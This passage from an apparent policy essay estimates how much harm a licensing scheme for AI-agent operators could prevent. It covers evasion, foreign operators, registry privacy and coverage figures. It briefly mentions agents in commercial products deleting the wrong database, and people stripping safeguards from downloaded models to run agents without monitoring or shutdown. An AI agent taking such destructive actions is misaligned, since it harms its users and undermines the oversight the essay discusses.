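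The government responded by requiring checks when many of the kits are sold. A 2022 rule treats these kits as guns, so sellers must be licensed, put a serial number on the main part and run a background check on the buyer. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025. Britain has long controlled ammunition, which homemade guns also need, through its firearm certificates. For agents, the equivalents would be rented chips and bank accounts, which are harder to make at home than a copy of a model.

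Even very strict licensing doesn't stop a determined person. In 2022 a man in Japan killed the former prime minister, Shinzo Abe, with a gun he had built himself. But Japan had recorded only one gun death in 2021. Making a gun takes skill, time and nerve, and hardly anyone who wants a gun makes one, so a license can prevent a lot of harm even though people can evade it.

That is only partly encouraging for AI. Someone has to build each homemade gun, but once one person has removed a model's safeguards, anyone can copy the result in minutes, so evasion could spread much faster. Databricks customers more than quadrupled their use of open-weight models in four months even though they had no license to avoid, which suggests that people switch easily.

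### Operators abroad and privacy at home

A country can't license operators who live somewhere else. An American license would not bind a person in Brazil whose agents write to Americans, and an American regulator can't reach a foreign host's servers. Foreign models are already heavily used. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that six Chinese models accounted for 111 of the 210 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handled in one November week. Some of those models run on American servers, though, and a regulator's reach depends on where the host is located.

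The services that agents connect to can partly make up for this. An American bank could refuse a foreign agent that had no recognized license, just as an American airport can turn away a foreign plane without the right papers. Countries would then need to recognize one another's licenses, as they mostly do for visiting drivers. The IETF draft copies the internet's domain name system, in which separate organizations set policy, run the registries and sell the names. Different countries could therefore run registries that work together. As with competing private examiners, a danger is that applicants would choose the country with the easiest exam.

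All of this requires people to hand over personal information that someone must then keep safe. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers who breached one of its contractors might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, many of them submitted as proof of age. A national register of agent operators would be a more attractive target, and a government could use it to find out which of its critics were using agents to organize.

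Pseudonymous codes reduce the danger but don't remove it. If websites query the registry each time an agent visits, the registry accumulates a record of everywhere the agent has been. The agent could instead carry a signed pass that websites can check without contacting the registry, but then a revoked license would remain usable until the pass expired. RealistSec's 15-minute passes are a fair compromise, because they would reveal to the registry only that an agent was running, and a suspension would take effect within 15 minutes.

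### How much coverage to expect

The gateways' figures give a rough estimate of how much activity license checks would cover. If only the developers of hosted models checked licenses, the checks would cover 44% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August and 69% of those on Databricks in November. If companies that host open-weight models had to check too, the checks would miss only what people run themselves or send to hosts abroad. I assume, without any data, that this is a fifth of all activity. The table combines each figure with the estimates from the last two sections, a share of 61% and an effect of 6%.

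| Who checks | Coverage | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of hosted models, on Vercel's mix | 44% | 1.6% |
| Developers of hosted models, on Databricks' mix | 69% | 2.5% |
| Those developers and domestic hosts of open-weight models | 80% | 2.9% |

The assumed 60% is near the middle of this range. Improving the exam would matter more than closing the gaps in coverage, because a license twice as effective would prevent more harm at 44% coverage (3.2%) than the current license does at 80%.

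These figures leave out people who change their behavior to avoid the license. Suppose coverage starts at 80%, and a quarter of the people it reaches switch to running a model themselves rather than take an exam. Coverage falls to 60%. Of every 1,000 units of harm, the license now prevents about 22, but agents responsible for 200 units now run without a provider to monitor them, filter their requests or switch them off. If losing those safeguards increases the harm they do by more than about 11%, the license causes more harm than it prevents. A lawmaker could limit this by keeping the exam short, or by having banks and websites check for licenses too, so that people couldn't avoid the requirement by switching models.

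Supporters of partial coverage reply that a license most needs to reach the strongest agents, which are hosted. A license that applied only to agents more capable than any downloadable model would indeed cover almost all use of them, because people could get them only through a provider. But the threshold would have to keep rising. Based on AISI's figures, a hacking ability that appears in a hosted model today will probably be available for download in four to seven months. AISI treats that interval as time for defenders to prepare. It is long enough for a provider to screen applicants, which OpenAI and Anthropic have done from the day they released a model, but hardly long enough for a public body to write an exam and test people with it.

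Even a weaker agent can cause an accident, such as deleting the wrong database. A license should still cover a fairly high share of accidents, because people doing ordinary work, such as an accountant reconciling the month's books, will usually pay for a hosted product instead of setting up a model at home. Several of the best-documented accidents, including those with Replit and Claude Code, involved commercial products of that kind. But people who mean harm have a strong reason to avoid licensed access. If nine in ten of them used downloaded models or stolen accounts, a license would reach at most a tenth of the harm they intend.
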